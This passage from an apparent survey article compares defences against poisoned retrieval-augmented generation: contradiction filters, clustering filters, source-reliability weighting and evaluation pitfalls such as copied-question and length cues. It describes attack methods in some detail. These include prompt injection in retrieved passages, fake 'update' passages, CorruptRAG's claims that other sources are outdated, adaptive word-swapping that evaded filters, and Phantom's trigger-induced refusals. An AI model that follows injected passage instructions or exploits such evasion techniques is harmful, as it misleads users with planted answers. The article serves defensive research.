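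These limits are hard to meet. With ten passages, two of them poisoned, m is 8. Even with μ close to ½, the NLI model must wrongly flag no more than about 6% of pairs of honest passages and miss no more than about 14% of real contradictions. With 20 passages, four of them poisoned, the limit on false alarms falls to about 3%, because each honest passage has more chances to be wrongly flagged as contradicting another. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues use is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Comparing short answers may be easier than either test, but the proof doesn't clearly apply to the system as built. It also assumes a large k and gives no failure rate for ten passages.

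The measured results are good when one passage in ten is malicious. Shen and colleagues put a prompt injection in either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked passage and measured accuracy on Natural Questions:

| Model and defence | No attack | Highest-ranked passage | Lowest-ranked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
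| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG reduces accuracy less than RobustRAG does when there is no attack, probably because the model writes the final answer from whole passages instead of a list of keywords. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for passages that state a falsehood but don't give the model an instruction.

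### The same method with more poison

Kumar and Sahaym's version of the contradiction filter did far worse. Across five test conditions, it missed 79% to 100% of the poisoned passages and removed 19% to 53% of the clean ones. In four of the conditions, the poisoned passages included a copy of the question. When they deleted the question from the Natural Questions passages, the filter missed 86.6% of the poisoned passages and removed 38.8% of the clean ones.

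The amount of poison explains much of the difference. Kumar and Sahaym planted five passages per question and retrieved ten, so poison could make up half of the retrieved passages, well above the one-fifth limit. Five passages that support the same false answer can easily form the largest consistent set, and the filter then removes the genuine passages that contradict them. Their filter also appears to compare whole passages, without first having a language model answer from each one. An NLI model may classify two genuine passages about different aspects of a subject as contradictory even if they support the same answer.

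Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG with three and then five poisoned passages in a set of ten. They used PoisonedRAG's published passages unmodified, so the poison probably didn't contain the question, which the published archive omits. The table gives the range of ASRs across HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO:

| Model and defence | Three poisoned | Five poisoned |
|---|---|---|
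| Llama-2-13B, none | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| Llama-2-13B, ReliabilityRAG | 12–18% | 30–48% |
| GPT-4o, none | 22–32% | 23–40% |
| GPT-4o, RobustRAG | 24–30% | 30–37% |
| GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG | 14–20% | 37–46% |

With Llama, both defences worked much better against three poisoned passages than against five. With GPT-4o and five poisoned passages, ReliabilityRAG raised the attack success rate on two of the three datasets, including from 30% to 46% on HotpotQA. The attack often failed when GPT-4o could read all ten passages, so the filter may have removed evidence that helped it avoid the false answer.

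### Treating agreement as suspicious

GuardRAG, the clustering filter described earlier, uses agreement in the opposite way. It removes the group of similar passages with the highest suspicion score:

- S = r · ln(n + 1) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the group's similarity to the question, n is the number of passages in it, σ is their average distance from the group's centre, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A group of five with r = 0.8 and σ = 0.3 scores about 4.8. A looser group of three with r = 0.7 and σ = 0.5 scores about 1.9, so GuardRAG removes the group of five.

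In Jiao and colleagues' comparison with RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, GuardRAG kept the attack success rate between 0% and 12%. It did well because the poisoned passages formed the tightest group, but its score doesn't measure whether a group's claim is true. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 passages per question as a suspicious group, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Near-identical copies, which GuardRAG drops before clustering, did not cause this loss of accuracy.

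An attacker can also make the group of poisoned passages less obvious. Jiao and colleagues wrote 15 candidate passages per question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five that best avoided clustering. The attack then succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defence. Splitting five passages into a group of three and a group of two succeeded on only 6% of questions.

If five passages agree, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG tend to keep their claim, while GuardRAG tends to remove the passages. Either response can be right, because the passages could come from five people who checked a fact or from one person who wrote the same false claim five ways, and the texts alone may not show which.

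### False corrections

Some attacks add reasons for the model to favor one passage over all the others. CorruptRAG inserts a claim that other sources are out of date and, as Kumar and Sahaym quote it, that "the latest data confirms" the false answer. AuthChain, Chang and colleagues' one-document attack, targets questions that link several facts. Tran and colleagues describe its document as containing a complete chain of evidence for the false answer, with signs of authority, and Kumar and Sahaym add that it includes timestamps. Chang and colleagues report that AuthChain succeeded more often than earlier attacks on six language models.

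*PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack that presents the falsehood as an update. According to Kumar and Sahaym, the passage can describe the older documents as correct when written and state that the facts have since changed, so it doesn't contradict those documents.

Suppose a user asks who runs the lighthouse at Port Ellery. Four older passages name the Harbour Trust. A newer one reads, "The Coastal Agency took over the lighthouse from the Harbour Trust in March." This is the only passage with the right answer if the takeover happened, and poison if it didn't. The wording, the embedding and the contradictions with other passages are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the question and the passages can't tell them apart.

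A majority vote rejects the update whether or not it is true, and a rule that prefers the latest information accepts it either way. TrustRAG's knowledge check can't reliably determine whether the update is true, because the model's training data may end before March.

The contradiction graph may not show a conflict. If the model's separate answers include dates, such as "the Harbour Trust, as of 2019" and "the Coastal Agency, since March", an NLI model could reasonably classify them as compatible. Both passages would then reach the final prompt, where the false one would look more current.

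The problem is smaller for facts that rarely change, such as who designed a building, though historians sometimes correct those too. Kumar and Sahaym didn't test whether any filter can separate poison from a genuine correction.

### Who supplied the passage, and when

A system can record facts about a passage that its author can't change by rewriting it, such as the account that uploaded it, the website it came from and the time it entered the collection. An attacker can, however, invent an author's name or a date written in the text. In the lighthouse example, a notice from the Coastal Agency's website would be much better evidence than the same sentence from an account created yesterday.

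RA-RAG, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2025), estimates each source's reliability in advance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses source reliability to reorder the retrieved passages. Kumar and Sahaym note that neither system has a defined way to update a source's rating as people confirm or refute its claims.

A weighted vote shows what a good record could add. If a question has two possible answers and sources make mistakes independently, the best weight for a source that is right with probability p is:

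- w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Two unpoisoned passages from separate 90% sources have a combined weight of 4.39, while three poisoned passages from separate 60% sources have a combined weight of 1.22. The two unpoisoned passages therefore outweigh the three poisoned ones, which would have won a simple count.

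The same arithmetic shows how an attacker could win:

- **Compromised sources:** If the attacker takes over one of the 90% sources, the poison's total rises to 3.41, against 2.20 for the remaining honest source. The attacker may not need to hack anything, since a false edit to a Wikipedia page benefits from Wikipedia's record.
- **False identities:** If new sources start at 60%, 11 fake ones have a combined weight of 4.46, enough to beat two 90% sources.
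- **New honest sources:** Starting new sources at 50% gives them a weight of zero, so no number of fake ones can win. But an honest newcomer then has no influence either, even if it is the first to report a real change.

Kumar and Sahaym use a source's record to adjust a filter's threshold instead. Their filter estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned and blocks it if the estimate reaches:

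- τ = 1 / (1 + ρκ)

Here ρ is how many times worse it is to miss a poisoned passage than to block a clean one, and κ is the level of distrust in the source. A new source starts with κ = 1, and its record can move κ between 0.25 and 20. If ρ is 5, the filter blocks a new source's passage when the estimated probability that it is poisoned reaches 17%. The threshold is 44% for a trusted source and 1% for a highly distrusted one, so a passage estimated at 30% would get through only if it came from the trusted source.

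This adjustment helps only if the filter already gives a passage more than a negligible chance of being poisoned. A camouflaged passage rated at 0.5% gets through even if it comes from the least trusted source.

Kumar and Sahaym's experiment can't show how well the adjustment works. In their data, the source's identity alone perfectly separated poisoned passages from clean ones, so they don't count any result that relies on it as evidence of detection. They also assume that another system verifies identities, and they didn't test an attacker who registers many of them. They list a threat that wording-based filters don't face, in which an attacker damages an honest source's record so that the system starts blocking it.

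### Search rank as a measure of trust

The closest available measurement comes from Shen and colleagues, who use a passage's search rank as a stand-in for its reliability. For sets of 50 passages, they give each passage 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The software draws 20 random pairs of passages according to these weights, the model answers from each pair, and the contradiction method selects among the results. They placed a prompt injection at different ranks and measured accuracy on RealtimeQA:

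| Model | No attack | Lowest-ranked passage | Highest-ranked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 72% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 69% |

A poisoned passage at the bottom of the list had no effect because the system almost never read it. With these weights, the lowest-ranked passage has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 pairs, whereas the highest-ranked one appears in about four. A poisoned passage at the top reduced accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points, which gives some idea of the damage a compromised trusted source could do.

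Whether rank is a good measure of trust depends on the search system. Shen and colleagues, who have web search in mind, point out that search engine operators have fought ranking manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues are less confident and treat both rank and timestamps as open to manipulation. In a system that ranks passages only by embedding similarity, a high rank is no evidence that the source is trustworthy. SilentRetrieval's planted passages usually reached the top five, so weighting by rank there would often give them more influence.

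## How should a filter be tested before it is trusted?

A filter can get a near-perfect score in a test without being able to recognise poison. If all the poisoned passages in the test share a trait that the clean ones lack, the filter only has to detect that trait, and an attacker who avoids it will get through. A sound test changes such traits one at a time and measures how often the filter misses poison and how often it flags clean passages, at the threshold the system will use.

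### How a test set can give the answer away

Suppose a developer tests a filter on poisoned passages of about 40 words and clean passages of about 200. A rule that removes everything under 100 words makes no mistakes. A filter trained on these passages may learn a similar rule, because it is the easiest one to find, and the developer couldn't tell from the filter's score that it had.

Kumar and Sahaym propose two measurements that a developer can take before running any filter:

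- Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include the whole target question.
- Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose word counts fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean passages.

If containment is near 1 or length overlap is near 0, a filter may score well by detecting only the copied question or the passage length. All four collections had a containment of 1.00 when the poisoned passages included the question. Length overlap was 1.00 on Natural Questions and 0.91 on the financial collection, but 0.00 on the medical and legal ones. On the medical collection, a rule that treats short passages as suspicious had an AUROC of 1.000, so a near-perfect result on that collection is not evidence that a filter uses anything except length or the copied question.

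### The survey of 21 evaluations

Kumar and Sahaym then checked the papers, code and released data behind 21 published evaluations of defences:

| Poison used in the evaluation | Number |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 |
| Omits the question but has an unusual length or repeated text | 5 |
| Has neither the question nor a length or repetition cue | 2 |
| Not enough published information to tell | 6 |

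The first group includes TrustRAG and RAGDefender. The second includes RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and the attention filter, whose evaluations repeated the false text between two and ten times in each passage.

Some of these 13 evaluations are still useful, because a shared trait matters only if the defence can exploit it. RobustRAG counts answers, for example, so a long passage gets no extra votes. But a reader can't tell from the published score how much of a filter's success came from the trait.

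Twelve of the 21 evaluations give no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter uses. Ten of these are clear cases. The other two must be among three borderline ones, including RobustRAG, which has no false-positive rate because it isn't a detector.

The test of D-SCAN, the detector that looks for concentrated attention, is the clearest example of a length cue. Kumar and Sahaym found that the clean passages in the test were all 100 words long, while the poisoned ones typically had between 119 and 162 words. Word count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. PoisonedRAG passages are usually much shorter than the poisoned ones in this test, so the cue came from how Ren and colleagues built the test, not from the attack.

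D-SCAN's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.93. It evaluates a whole set of five passages, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a rule that flags any set containing a passage of more than 100 words would probably have done better. D-SCAN evidently doesn't use length that well. It may respond to something more useful, but the test can't show whether it does.

### Making the poison longer

The padding experiment described earlier also shows how much filters depend on length. Kumar and Sahaym kept the copied question in each poisoned medical passage and padded the passage to the length of a clean document, so only the length and the added text changed.

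The perplexity filter and RAGuard did worse only when the padding was real prose. Other filters also failed with shuffled words, which keep the length and vocabulary of real prose but not its meaning. The table shows their miss rates:

| Filter | No padding | Medical prose | Shuffled words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG's clustering stage | 0.0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% | 40.5% | 15.1% | 0.5% |
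| DRS | 70.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 60.5% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's trained filter | 0.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Containment filter | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TrustRAG doesn't measure length. It probably failed because the padding, which makes up most of each passage, differs from one passage to the next. That would push the passages' embeddings too far apart for TrustRAG's fixed similarity limit. RAGDefender caught more of the poison, but it removed 36% of the clean passages when the padding was shuffled and 60% when it was medical prose, up from 5.5% without padding.

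Shuffled padding would be a poor choice for a real attacker, because a perplexity filter catches all of it and a search for the copied question works as well as before. The experiment still shows that a miss rate of zero on the short passages was a poor predictor of how TrustRAG or the trained filter would perform on longer ones.

The most important trait varies by collection. Deleting the question raised the trained filter's miss rate by 0.9 percentage points on the medical collection and 42.1 points on the financial one. Matching the length raised it by 98.3 points on the medical collection and 1.4 points on the financial one. A developer who tested only question deletion on the medical collection would have concluded that the filter was robust.

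### When the ranking survives but the filter fails

Suppose a filter estimates the probability that each passage is poisoned and removes those at 0.5 or above. It gives three poisoned passages 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92, and three clean ones 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The attacker pads the poisoned passages, and their scores fall to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. Each still scores higher than every clean passage, so the AUROC remains 1, but the filter now removes nothing. A threshold of 0.1 would remove all three.

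Something similar happened to Kumar and Sahaym's trained filter on the padded medical passages:

| Padding | AUROC | Miss rate at the filter's threshold | Miss rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prose | 0.880 | 98.5% | 57.0% |
| Shuffled words | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Invented words | 0.999 | 97.4% | 0.0% |

The filter would look good in an evaluation that reported only its AUROC of 0.953 on poisoned passages with shuffled words, even though the filter in use missed nearly all of these passages. A new threshold would completely fix the filter for passages with invented words.

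The filter had learned to associate short passages with poisoning, so it treated normal length as evidence that a passage was clean. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without the length feature, its miss rate on the shuffled-word passages fell from about 99% to 3%. A different type of model, trained on all the same features, missed none of these passages, so the misses were partly due to how this filter combined its features.

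A defender who hasn't seen the attack can still set the threshold from the scores of clean passages. When Kumar and Sahaym tried this on the passages padded with medical prose, the miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0% and the false-positive rate rose by about 1.5 points. A threshold that allowed more false positives would catch more poisoned passages, as the last column of the table shows.

Resetting a filter's threshold does little if the filter can no longer rank poisoned passages above clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the poisoned medical passages and also matched their length, the trained filter's AUROC fell to 0.503, close to chance. Resetting the threshold then lowered the miss rate by only about three points.

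On Natural Questions, the rule that treats short passages as suspicious has an AUROC of 0.806, but it catches no poison at a 5% false-positive rate because the shortest passages are clean. The perplexity filter had the same problem on this dataset.

Easy test sets also hide bad thresholds. Kumar and Sahaym compared three ways of setting their filter's threshold on 26 combinations of collection and attack. In 12 of them, all three methods led to the same decision about every passage, because the scores were so extreme that the exact threshold hardly mattered.

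### What false positives cost

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to every passage the system retrieves. If a question retrieves ten clean passages, the average loss is:

- 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 clean passages per question

With ten clean passages per question and a 5% false-positive rate, a filter wrongly removes an average of 0.5 passages per question. If the errors are independent, the chance that a question loses at least one passage is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average loss is 0.1 passages, and about 10% of questions lose at least one.

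The damage depends on how many of those passages contain the answer, and is much smaller when several do. Suppose only one passage does, attackers target one question in 1,000, and an attack succeeds 70% of the time without a filter. Out of 100,000 questions, 70 would get the attacker's answer. A filter that catches all the poison prevents these 70 false answers, but at a 5% false-positive rate it also removes the only useful passage for about 5,000 questions. It is worth using only if a planted answer does more than about 70 times as much harm as a missing passage. That may be true for medical advice, but is less likely for trivia.

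Tests in which half the cases are poisoned can obscure how often a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of poisoned sets of passages and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a balanced test, 89% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.84. If only one question in 1,000 is under attack, then out of 100,000 questions it raises 80 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct.

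Ren and colleagues used balanced pairs of this kind and reported AUROC and F1, but no false-positive rate. F1 can look acceptable here even when the detector is useless, because a detector that flags every set has an F1 of 0.67. In their comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.68 on all three datasets, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.54.

### RAG Security Bench

RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences, avoids some of these problems. It covers five question datasets and two enlarged versions of each, with 100 target questions for each category of attack. Zhang and colleagues excluded questions for which the system gave the target answer even without an attack, so a high attack success rate can't come from the model's ordinary mistakes. They also report both error rates for the three defences that remove passages: a perplexity filter, a filter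 for unusually long embeddings, and TrustRAG.

TrustRAG did best overall. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 62% to 5% and removed only 3% of the clean passages. But almost all the passages retrieved under this attack were poisoned, so there were few clean ones to remove.

The results for Phantom are a better guide to ordinary use. Phantom tries to make a system refuse any question that contains a chosen trigger. With cosine similarity, the retriever returned almost none of its passages, so the retrieved passages were nearly all clean. TrustRAG still removed 26% of the clean passages on Natural Questions, 31% on HotpotQA and 50% on MS-MARCO. (The triggers in the questions may have affected these figures somewhat.)

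Phantom also shows why a test must check that the retriever still finds the poison. Without any defence, its success rate on Natural Questions was 0% with cosine similarity and 97% with the dot product. Even a filter that did nothing would therefore appear to stop the attack completely if it were tested with cosine similarity.

TrustRAG's false-positive rate was far higher on the enlarged datasets. In the medium version, Zhang and colleagues added five texts with the correct answer for each target question. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG then removed 78% to 100% of the clean passages, depending on the attack, compared with 0% to 26% before the additions. Accuracy was 65% to 76%, while the same system answered at least 98% of questions correctly with no attack and no defence.

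This test is harsher than it looks because Zhang and colleagues made the added honest passages in almost the same way as an attacker makes PoisonedRAG passages. They had GPT-4o-mini write the texts and put the target question in front of each one. A filter that looks for copied questions or similar embeddings can hardly tell the two kinds apart. Still, some real documents have this form, such as help pages that state a question and then answer it.

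Some of the reported error rates can't be correct. For one version of CorruptRAG on Natural Questions, the perplexity filter's miss rate and false-positive rate are both reported as zero, which would mean it classified passages with 100% accuracy, but its reported accuracy is 22%. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time under this filter, so the miss rate is probably the wrong figure.

RAG Security Bench provides little evidence about camouflaged passages. All four of its black-box attacks that aim for a specific false answer include the exact question, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test versions without it.

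### What a sound test reports

Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules. Combined with the problems in the other studies, they suggest that an evaluation should report:

1. Results for the same poison with and without the copied question.
2. Results for poison that matches the clean passages in length, using both meaningful and meaningless padding.
3. Retrieval survival after every change, along with a check that the passage still makes the false claim.
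4. The miss rate and false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test, as well as the AUROC.
5. The false-positive rate on questions that nobody has attacked, including some for which many honest passages agree.
6. How often the system gives the target answer when there is no poison.
7. Results for an adaptive attack, which someone has designed to beat this particular filter.

Retrieval survival and the miss rate are easiest to interpret together. If the miss rate counts only the poisoned passages that the retriever returns, then:

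- share of poison that reaches the model = retrieval survival × miss rate

For example, only 18% of the medical passages were still retrieved without the question and the length cue. Kumar and Sahaym's filter missed all of those, so 18% of the poisoned passages reached the model, which is much less alarming than a 100% miss rate sounds.

Their adaptive attack on Natural Questions was more successful. It started from real passages with one fact changed, then swapped individual words. The attacker could learn only whether a passage got past the filter, and had up to 500 attempts per passage. The trained filter's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%, and the retriever still returned 87% of the passages, so 85% reached the model.

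Kumar and Sahaym ran the same passages through filters the attack was not tuned to beat. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 16.2% to 89.7% and RAGDefender's from 0% to 36.8%. TrustRAG's clustering stage missed only 6.9%, but its false-positive rate rose from 19.8% to 48.7%. An attacker who tuned the passages against TrustRAG would probably get more of them past it.

The starting figures in this test are doubtful. Kumar and Sahaym describe the original passages as having no copied question, but RAGuard's starting miss rate of 16.2% is much closer to its rate in their main test with the question included (19.1%) than without it (76.3%). The retrieval rate also matches the version with the question. Part of the rise in RAGuard's miss rate may therefore come from deleting the question rather than from the adaptive search.

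### How far to trust the survey

Kumar and Sahaym's study is a preprint. A conference rejected an earlier version, and they have withdrawn all of that version's results. They publish the reviews in full and list the mistakes they found, which makes the new version easier to check but doesn't replace independent replication.

The experiments also use only 40 test questions per condition, one small retriever in the main tests, and no reranker. If a filter misses no poisoned passages in 40 questions, its true failure rate per question could still be as high as 7%, with 95% confidence.

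Kumar and Sahaym's two warning measurements are also less reliable for individual filters than for whole collections. They checked 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter, and the measurements predicted the wrong direction of change in 40 of them, only slightly better than guessing. Kumar and Sahaym claim only that the measurements predict which collections will produce near-perfect scores, and they have tested that on four collections.

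The count of published evaluations doesn't depend on these experiments. Anyone can check the released code to confirm that an attack puts the question into its passages, or read a paper to confirm that it gives no false-positive rate. Eight evaluations used a copied question, and the number could be as high as 14 because Kumar and Sahaym couldn't classify six others.
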